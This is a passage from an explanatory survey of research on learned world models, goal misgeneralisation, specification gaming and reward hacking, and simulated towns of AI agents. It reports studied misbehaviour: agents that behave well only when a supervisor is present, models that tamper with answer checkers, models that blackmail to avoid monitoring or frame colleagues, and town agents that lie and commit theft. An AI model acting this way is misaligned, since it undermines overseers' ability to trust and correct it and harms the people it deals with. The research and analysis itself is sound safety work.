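The linear probes did badly because they classified discs as black or white. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network instead records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc switches between these two categories after every turn, so a linear probe with fixed weights can pick out the current player's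 discs but not the black ones. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some piece of information.

Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Engine noise shows how fast a car is going, but muffling the noise doesn't slow the car down. To find out whether the internal board affects the predictions, researchers have to intervene, which means changing the board and seeing whether the predictions change.

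Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its calculation and adjusted the 512 numbers in small steps until the probe read one square differently, for example E6 as black instead of white. Each step was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the list of numbers, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. The probe itself stayed the same. Then they let the calculation continue, repeating the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers otherwise tended to restore the original colour.

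Changing the colour of E6 makes some moves legal and others illegal. If the network uses its internal board, its predictions should fit the altered board, even though the list of moves it was given hasn't changed. The researchers tried this in 2,000 positions. Where the altered board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted one error for each illegal move included and one for each legal move left out. In positions that can occur in a game, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Each illegal move included displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means an average of 0.12 is about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

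Half of the test positions could never arise in legal play, and for these the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain this, because no game contains such a position. Adjusting 512 numbers may change more than one square, but an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the right set of moves so consistently. The experiment shows that the network's internal representation of the board helps determine its predictions, which the probe alone could not show.

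### Directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network could learn a street map from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and calculated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and the compass direction of every step. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after randomly varying the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

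The usual measures suggested that all three networks had learned the map. Nearly every direction they proposed was possible at the current intersection. The network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that were not in its training data. A linear probe could also identify the current intersection in over 90% of cases.

The researchers then applied two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. When two routes lead to different situations, some continuation is possible after one but not after the other, and the distinction test measures how many of these differences the network recognises. Both tests rest on the idea behind the ε-transducer, which merges histories if and only if they have the same future.

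| Training routes | Possible next direction | Intersection found by a probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Varied shortest | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

These failures mattered in practice when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with a random one that was also possible. When they did this at 1% of steps, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% of steps it fell to 8%. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so at the 1% rate no more than about a third of routes would have included a detour, and the network seems to have recovered from hardly any of them. The network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers intervened at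 half of all steps.

Even that network had not learned the real map. When the researchers tried to draw a map consistent with 6,400 of its routes, they had to add streets that ran in physically impossible directions and passed over other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

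Training data had a similar effect in Othello. Li and colleagues had trained a second version of Othello-GPT on championship games, in which players choose good moves and leave many legal ones untried. Vafa and colleagues found that this version usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and that it failed immediately when they forced unexpected moves on it. The version trained on random games played almost perfectly when tested with the same kind of forced moves. Expert games are a poor record of the rules because they rarely show what happens after a bad move.

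Random data are not always better, though. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks in various ways and had each one play Black against programs that made only legal moves. When White moved at random, a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 11% for a network trained on 16 million human games. Perhaps the second network often won quickly and so had fewer chances to make an illegal move. When White instead chose whichever legal move made an illegal reply most likely, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 97% of games. All 24 networks made illegal moves at least some of the time.

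### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to tides and falling stones. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned this law.

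Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's equations, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a network to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

A network that had learned Newton's law should easily learn other quantities that follow from it. To test this, the researchers trained theirs a little further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, then compared its predictions of the rest with the correct values. The predictions were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect. For a comparison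 model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

The comparison is not entirely fair. The force on a small planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly does, because the mass cancels out of its acceleration. The network could therefore learn very little about the planets' masses from their positions, while the comparison model received the masses directly. This may explain errors about mass, but it doesn't obviously explain why a formula would leave out distance.

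The researchers also found the problem in a world where nothing was hidden, a line of five positions on which an agent could step left, step right or stay put. A network of the same general type always predicted a possible step. But after further training on small tasks whose answers depended only on the agent's position, it scored 0.48 out of 1 for giving the same answer to different sequences that ended in the same position.

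When the Othello networks were trained further to reproduce the board, they often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks had recovered just "enough of" the board for their original task of predicting the next move. Merging the two bedrooms in the robot's house is similarly harmless while the charger is in the kitchen. Two boards with the same legal moves can be interchangeable for predicting the next move, but not for working out who has more discs.

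In *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply from Stanford, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the orbit result to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated random code. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly, so it could hardly have calculated distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

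What these networks then learned depended on how many past positions they received as input. When a network received the last 100, a linear probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. When it received only the last two, the reverse was true. So the first network seems to have continued a curve, as Kepler might have done, and the second to have calculated the next step from the present force, as in Newton's mechanics. The networks that received more past positions predicted better.

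This helps explain the failure to find Newton's law, since an ellipse predicts an orbit well. But these simulations left out the planets' masses and kept the sun's mass the same, so the force depended only on position and was easier to find than in the original experiment. The Stanford team also used probes without interventions, so their results show that the force could be read from the network but not that the network used it.

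### Why the results don't contradict each other

Othello-GPT's apparent success and the orbit network's apparent failure come from different measurements. A system can predict well without an internal map, as the random Connect 4 player does. A network may also hold a readable map that it doesn't use. In most of their chess networks, Balogh and Jelasity found that the board a probe could read had no causal role in the predictions. Even a map that affects the predictions, as in Othello-GPT, may leave out details that other tasks need.

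A network has learned a reusable law only if it gives correct answers to kinds of questions that played no part in training, such as the force on a planet when the training data contained only positions. Researchers can test for this only by asking such questions, so scores on new levels from the same generator, as in CoinRun, are not enough.

The difference also matters for learned simulators used to train other agents. A developer who measures only how well a simulator predicts typical runs won't notice that it handles detours badly.

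### Language models as simulators of grid worlds

A language model can also simulate a toy world if it is given the rules in words, in which case it only has to apply them, not discover them. *Foundation Models as World Models* tests this on a five-by-five grid with four moves from each square, for a total of 100 cases. With the rules spelt out, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 got every case right. When they had to infer what "up" or "left" does to the coordinates, they got 96% and 97% right, respectively. The smallest model tested, Gemma 2b, got only 13% right even with full rules. At the edges, models sometimes blocked moves that should have been possible.

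These models are all old now, and each question concerned one step. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models a harder task. Each model received a grid of about 250 cells, a full set of rules and a list of up to 64 events, such as reflecting a region or moving objects until they hit an obstacle. It had to work out the final contents of every cell in a single reply, without running code, and one wrong cell made the whole answer wrong.

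With no events, all six models copied the grid almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, got 95% of grids right after one event but only 13% after 64. Over lists of 8 to 64 events, it got 41% right overall, Claude 5 Sonnet got 26%, and the other four each got less than 8%.

Small errors that accumulate, as the simulation lemma describes, could account for the drop from 95% to 13%. If a model handled each event correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 64 right about 14% of the time (0.97⁶⁴). So GPT-5.6 Sol need not have become worse at applying the rules as the lists grew longer.

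The size of a simulator's errors also matters. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar success rates, but when both were wrong, Kimi had a median of 14 wrong cells and MiniMax had 67. An agent might still learn something useful in Kimi's version of the world. For a grid, though, the language model would do better to write a short program that applies the rules, since a correct program stays accurate however many events there are.

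### Small networks and large language models

Othello-GPT and the orbit network were small, and each learned from one kind of clean, artificial data. Large language models learn from human text about nearly everything, so they may learn differently. A network that only has to continue orbits gains nothing from a law that also covers tides, but a model that has to predict text about both might do better with one law than with two sets of shortcuts. Because its training text includes Newton's law, a language model can also state the law and apply it to a new problem, which the orbit network could not do. But people discovered that law and wrote it down, so this ability is not evidence that a network can derive a law from raw observations.

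Some evidence suggests that internal maps are not limited to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the models recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and learned very similar board features. These models are closer to the ones people use, but the Othello games were as clean as before, so the experiment addresses only half of the objection.

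*From Word to World* (2025) reports on models that predict what happens next in text worlds. In SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state correctly 57% of the time without examples and 73% with three examples. Open models trained directly on recorded runs reached 98%. Models pretrained on human text can therefore learn to predict a toy world very well. But the orbit network also predicted very well, so accurate prediction alone does not show that a model has learned the world's rules.

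Vafa and colleagues found the most direct evidence that language models have the same weakness by giving eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. Suppose one description says that A is in seat 1 and B in seat 2, and another says B is in seat 2 and C in seat 3. Both imply the same arrangement, so any further statement should be acceptable after both or after neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement, yet it passed this kind of consistency test only 21% of the time.

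That was in 2024, and models have improved enormously since then. A model that completes the later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game has probably worked out reusable rules, at least within that game. This is better evidence of such rules than a high rate of correct predictions, but it concerns what a model works out while playing, not what it learned in training. Results from the small networks already disprove the general claim that a model that predicts well has always learned the underlying law, but they don't show how often large models fall short in the same way. Researchers could measure this directly by repeating the seating test on current models, since it requires only a model's answers and no access to its internal activity.

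## Demonstrating wrong goals in small worlds

The orbit network predicted the planets well without having learned Newton's law. Similarly, an agent can earn every available reward in training without having learned the goal its designers intended. Nobody notices as long as both goals lead to the same actions. Researchers can rearrange a toy world so that the two goals lead to different actions, then watch what the agent does.

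### Two failures in one corridor

In training, the agent starts in cell 1 of the five-cell corridor and the coin is in cell 5. If the agent can also see where the coin is, "go right" and "go to the coin" are different policies, but they always choose the same action in training and earn the same return, 0.729. Their actions differ when the agent starts in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 1. An agent that goes right walks to cell 5, stays there and earns 0, while one that goes to the coin takes two steps left and earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

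These policies produce the same record in the original training environment, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. The agent learns whichever one the learning method finds more easily, and going right is simpler because the agent can ignore the coin. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

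In specification gaming, the agent earns the stated reward in a way its designer did not intend. Suppose that, to speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step right into cell 3. An agent that goes straight to the coin now earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9³, or about 1.18. An agent that steps back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever never reaches the coin, but it collects the bonus on every other move and earns 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, which is the most any policy can earn under this reward.

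Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two failures by the agent's score on the stated reward, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralisation. The remedies differ too. Removing the bonus stops the pacing, but no change to the coin's reward would help an agent that has only ever seen the coin on the right.

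### The moved coin

To see whether trained agents make this mistake, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game that other researchers had built to measure memorising. They trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

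Counting missed coins understates the problem, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

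Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents went past it far less often, and adding more such levels reduced this further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make agents go to coins anywhere in the level, including places where they had never seen one. Mazes needed more variety, because agents trained with cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. So there is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

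The learned goal does not have to match the reward perfectly, even in training. In another maze, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

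Researchers have to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit. For example, the CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that agents could walk through. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. This part had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses the agent's actions.

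It is also possible that an agent has no goal and is just following a fixed habit. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how well the two explanations predict the agent's route τ. For the goal explanation, they calculate

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where the sum runs over possible goals R and η(R) is the weight given to each one in advance. They calculate a similar sum over fixed habits. If the goals predict the route better and the agent earns little reward, they count it as goal misgeneralisation. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares, a route to the goal's old position came out as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. For a route that mostly wandered at random, the figure was 0.07. They made up these routes to check the definition, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds.

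### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grids that illustrate eight safety problems. Each grid has a visible reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In some grids the two differ, so researchers can measure specification gaming directly. The other grids, where the two are the same, pose different safety problems.

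One of these is a boat race in which the agent is meant to sail clockwise around a track for 100 steps. It gains 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point on every step. An agent that steps onto an arrow tile and back off gains 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, or 50 in a full run, which is as much as it would get by sailing laps. The hidden score is clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement, so stepping back and forth scores about 0.

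In another grid, the agent can take a short route to its destination across a forbidden tile or a longer one around it. A supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the agent can see whether it is. Crossing the tile costs 30 in the visible reward only when the supervisor is there, but it always costs 30 in the hidden score. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the values for each route, from which one can calculate the averages for three policies:

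| Policy | Visible reward, supervised | Visible reward, unsupervised | Average visible reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go around | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Always cross the tile | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Cross only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

The policy that behaves well only under supervision earns the highest visible reward. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning methods on these grids for a million steps, with 20 runs each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both methods learned to cross the tile when the supervisor was absent and to move back and forth in the boat race. Leike and colleagues say they expected these results. Crossing the tile unsupervised earns a visible reward of 44, compared with 41 for avoiding it.

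Outcomes are harder to predict with language models because they already have associations with things like boats and supervisors. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grids to text and tested four models, with 50 steps per run. The instructions listed the available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards, partly so that the models would not recognise the test and change their behaviour. All four models took the short route across the tile whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, had an average visible reward of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39.

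Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, but a model that didn't know the tile was forbidden would behave the same way. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would go around the tile when the supervisor was present.

Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. These models did badly on both scores at first. In the boat race, the two largest learned to step back and forth, with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. On the grid with the supervisor, the largest model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that always crosses the tile can average a visible reward of only 32, so the model must have gone around it in many of the supervised runs. The 15-point gap between its scores is what one would expect if it still crossed the tile in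 every unsupervised run. It seems to have learned what the supervisor's presence meant and taken advantage of it, although the researchers ended this run before training had fully settled.

Asking the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and giving them more detailed feedback on individual steps did not solve the problem. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut immediately, and so never tried the behaviour the designers wanted.

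A good hidden score can also mislead. One grid tests whether an agent interferes with its own off switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score there, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect. It walked straight into the switch and, when this shut it down, concluded that it had collected the object.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes a way to catch some passes of this kind. In its example, an agent moving on a grid must follow a rule that if it visits a marked square, it must later visit another square, called "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves and obey the rule, but one obeys it only because it never visits the first square. Bacchiani tells them apart by checking whether each route would still obey the rule if resetting were impossible. If it would, the route provides no evidence that the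 agent would ever reset.

### From small exploits to unrelated misbehaviour

An agent that has learned to go right in CoinRun can't do much harm with this goal outside the game. But a language model uses the same network for every task, so bad behaviour learned in one task might affect the others. Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested this in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) by training models on demonstrations of harmless exploits, then observing their behaviour in other settings. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the models also exploited flaws in new environments, and in some cases showed wider misbehaviour unrelated to the training examples.

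These models learned by imitating exploits in their training data, so it is unclear whether exploits have the same effect when a model learns them by earning rewards. The two kinds of training can also interact. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes a small environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks its answer. When as few as 1% of the examples a model imitated contained tampering, the model learned to tamper, and the behavior came back during later training on rewards.

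Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used much more realistic training environments, which were coding tasks that the company used to train its real products. A model trained on these tasks learned to exploit them, and afterwards it cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share its trainers' aims.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result in an environment that anyone can inspect. They used 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that correct programs would fail. A model could pass by making the program quit before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into it, and the instructions hinted at both tricks. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 four or five times under each condition.

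They then measured misbehaviour unrelated to programming. An automated auditor put each model through 101 invented situations, and another model rated the conversations on eight kinds of bad behaviour. They also ran two other scenarios 100 times each. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it, and in the other, it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. The overall score was the average of these ten measures.

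By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time, and their misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Misbehaviour rose as the cheating began, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models trained on a repaired environment, where the tricks no longer worked, also misbehaved less. In another condition, the researchers told the models in their instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models also cheated, but their misbehaviour scores were about as low as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

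So the cheating did not cause the wider misbehaviour by itself. The model's associations with cheating also seem to have mattered. Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character. They tried to break this association beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploits as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat its scores were higher still, from 0.37 to 0.55. Documents that created a new association worked better. After training on documents that said cheats tend to judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat began to judge actions this way too.

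A small network trained in a grid world is a poor guide to how far a bad habit will spread in a language model, because the network was not trained on text and so has not learned what kind of agent cheats.

The wider misbehaviour does not always appear in language models either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that these models consistently learned to cheat, but only some runs of some models led to wider misbehaviour. Telling the models that cheating was acceptable had no measurable benefit, though a reply in the discussion of Golechha and colleagues' post acknowledges that the rates were too low and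 uncertain to conclude much from this. The experiment in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* found no wider misbehaviour, but its models rarely managed to cheat, so it hardly tested whether learning to cheat leads to wider misbehaviour.

### What a demonstration proves

The moved coin supports an argument in four steps:

1. Agents trained with a correct reward competently pursued something else.
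2. So a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal.
3. The failure became much rarer when the coin's position varied in a few training levels. So the fixed position was part of the cause, and it was enough to produce the failure with this game, this type of network and this learning method.
4. Another environment with a similar coincidence may produce the same failure, unless something there prevents it.

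The second step holds even if CoinRun barely resembles the target environment, and the third depends on the comparison with other training levels. The fourth depends on the target environment. Langosco and colleagues think, plausibly, that suitable coincidences are common in complex environments, but they also say that a coincidence is by no means sufficient. Even in CoinRun, placing coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level gave enough variation for the agent to learn the right goal.

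None of this shows how often agents will learn wrong goals elsewhere. Even the rate in CoinRun depends on where the designers put the coins. The baseline that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50% of levels because the coin was often on its path, and the designers could have made this figure almost anything by moving the coins. Estimating a rate for household robots would require knowing how often their training contains such a coincidence, how often they learn the wrong goal from it, and how often the coincidence no longer holds in homes.

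The researchers built these worlds to produce the failure. Critics may object to this, but it does not weaken the second step. Similarly, a locksmith who spends a month learning to pick a lock has still refuted the manufacturer's claim that nobody can pick it.

The objection does succeed against claims about frequency. Jose and Stastny's models cheated nearly 100% of the time, but the tests rejected correct programs and the instructions hinted at the tricks. We therefore can't infer much from this rate about models that can succeed honestly and have to discover the tricks themselves. But the difference in wider misbehaviour between these models and the comparison models was a real discovery, because the training tasks did not involve blackmail or framing a colleague, and both groups faced the same temptations afterwards.

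A demonstration can also succeed when its result follows from the rules by simple arithmetic. In the grid with the supervisor, anyone who reads the rules can work out that an agent earns the most by crossing the tile only when unsupervised. Training an agent there mainly shows that the learning method works. In CoinRun, both policies earned the full reward, so nobody could have calculated from the rules which one the agents would learn.

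Sometimes it isn't clear that the agent did anything wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might well have done the same. The result shows that the agent preferred colour to shape, but that preference is a wrong goal only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines.

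Leike and colleagues recognised that their grids could seem unfair, since an agent has no obvious way to tell that stepping back and forth isn't a legitimate way to race. They replied that real designers also leave things out of the rewards they write, and that an agent should follow the spirit of its instructions. This is a reasonable demand on a language model, which has been trained on text about races, but not on a new network that learns the task only from the reward.

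Çağatan and Zhao checked how much of the failure was due to unclear instructions. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The related model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction. The clearer instruction closed a little over half of the gap between the two models, which suggests that unclear instructions caused part of the failure in this test.

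Finally, a developer can dismiss a demonstration if the target lacks the condition that caused the failure. If a robot's training includes coins in every part of the house, the CoinRun result is no reason to expect the robot to run past them. But the developer has to know which coincidences remain in the training, and there may be many that nobody has thought of. Small tests can reveal some of them, but as Leike and colleagues point out, passing a test suite does not prove that there are no problems.

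## Simulated societies of AI agents

In a toy world with many agents, each agent's environment includes all the others. Unlike a scripted guard, these agents respond to one another, so the same action in the same place may work at one time and fail at another. In CoinRun, for example, the coin stays where the generator puts it. If a second agent could take it first, the first agent's best route would depend on what the second one did.

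Small differences between agents can then grow. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a simple world of this sort, adapted from an earlier test called GovSim, in which a group shares a pool of up to 100 units of a resource. Each round, every agent privately decides how many units to take. Whatever is left doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. A run lasts at most 12 rounds.

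Suppose there are five agents and the pool starts full. If each takes 10 units per round, 50 remain and double to 100, so they can continue to the end and collect 600 units. If one of them takes 11 every time and the others still take 10, the pool starts the next five rounds at 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, and the agents empty it in the sixth round with a total of 293, less than half as much. The agents can see earlier harvests, so the others might respond by taking less to save the pool, or more before it runs out.

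Ten agents in one world are therefore not ten independent observations. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. If the behaviour of n members of a group has a correlation of ρ, the group provides about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent individuals. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.8. A single run also can't show how much the outcome varies between runs, however many agents it contains. To find out, researchers have to start the whole society again.

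### From Smallville to Emergence World

In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google built Smallville, a town of 25 agents that ran on ChatGPT, according to DeepTech's Chinese news report *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026). Each agent kept a record of what it had seen and done, looked up entries that were recent, important or relevant, and occasionally wrote general conclusions about them. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) interviewed the agents for *Generative Agents*, their paper about the town, and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. The full system's answers ranked higher than those from versions that lacked parts of the memory. This shows that the agents seemed human to the raters, but not that a real town would behave the same way.

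*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent town from the company Emergence AI. It has over 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and agents can use some of their tools only in the right place. Each agent has a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships, and can talk to nearby agents, send messages and post on a public billboard. A proposal to change the rules passes if at least 70% of the agents support it. The town also receives live news and New York's weather.

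Energy is the scarce resource. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Agents can earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also beg or steal. The agents' prompt gave them the broad goal "to live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", although according to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's blog post about the project, the environment as a whole had no goal and the agents simply had to earn energy to survive.

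### Five towns

The researchers ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days, with the same ten roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. To save money, they chose fairly cheap models. They ran each set-up "several times" but published the figures from only one representative run of each.

The paper defines a crime as a successful punch, theft or act of arson. Lying didn't count as a crime. Another language model searched the logs for deception, and the researchers checked its findings against records such as the credit ledger. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI, and most of the other figures come from the paper.

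| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, when the ledger showed that it still had some. The count is higher than the number of separate lies, because the same claim made to five neighbours counts five times. It excludes 11 cases in which agents spread false claims as part of experiments they had announced.

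The total number of crimes in the mixed town is uncertain. The blog post gives 352, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by an agent called Flora, while an appendix to the paper lists 56. The breakdown also seems to include a threat by another agent, although threats are not crimes under the paper's definition.

Press reports added to the confusion. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* attributes the 683 crimes to the ten Gemini agents together in one passage and to "just one" in another. The total is for the whole town, an average of about 68 per agent. The Romanian report *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* describes a couple in the Gemini town who burned down buildings, one of whom then chose to be removed from the simulation. But all ten agents in that town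 survived, and Akkil and colleagues place Flora's arson campaign in the mixed town. Angelo's *Fortune* article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) repeats the counts without mentioning that each town was run several times.

The totals also don't account for how long each town lasted. Gemini's 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's 183 in about four days both come to about 46 a day. The Gemini town had more crimes mainly because its agents survived longer. In the mixed town, the count levelled off. The deaths of seven of its ten agents are a simpler explanation for this than restraint, which Akkil and colleagues suggest as a possibility.

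### One published run per model

Akkil and colleagues report that each town's general behaviour was consistent across runs, so the large differences are probably not flukes. But they don't give the number of runs or the range of results, so a reader can't tell whether every Claude town was free of crime, or whether another Gemini town might have had 300 crimes instead of 683.

The number of runs matters a lot even when the results all agree. If n independent runs have no crime, one can be 95% confident only that the share of such towns with any crime is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 95% after one run, 63% after three and 26% after ten. The researchers say that their results don't support a ranking of models.

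The mixed town is even harder to interpret. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the breakdown. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three, although its role was to create conflict and its role description even suggested physical confrontations. Agents with the same model in the same town can therefore behave very differently. Each role in this town also had only one model, so the run can't separate the effect of the model from that of the role. To separate them, the researchers would have to repeat the run many times with the models in different roles.

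One of the developers' main conclusions is that an agent's safety depends on the agents around it. Their example is Kade, an agent running on Claude, which committed no violations in the Claude town but threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that the agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of its neighbours. But Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, and nobody in the Claude town did anything like that, so retaliation would explain the thefts equally well.

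Kade's numbers are also very small, with 3 violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 in the Claude town. If its rate had been the same in both, it would have had about a 26% chance of committing none in the Claude town. The other nine Claude agents there also committed none, which makes a real difference between the towns more likely but doesn't explain it. Researchers could put one scripted arsonist in a town of Claude agents. If the others stole only from the arsonist, they would be retaliating, but if they began to steal from one another, the case for drift would be much stronger.

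### Actions the designers supplied

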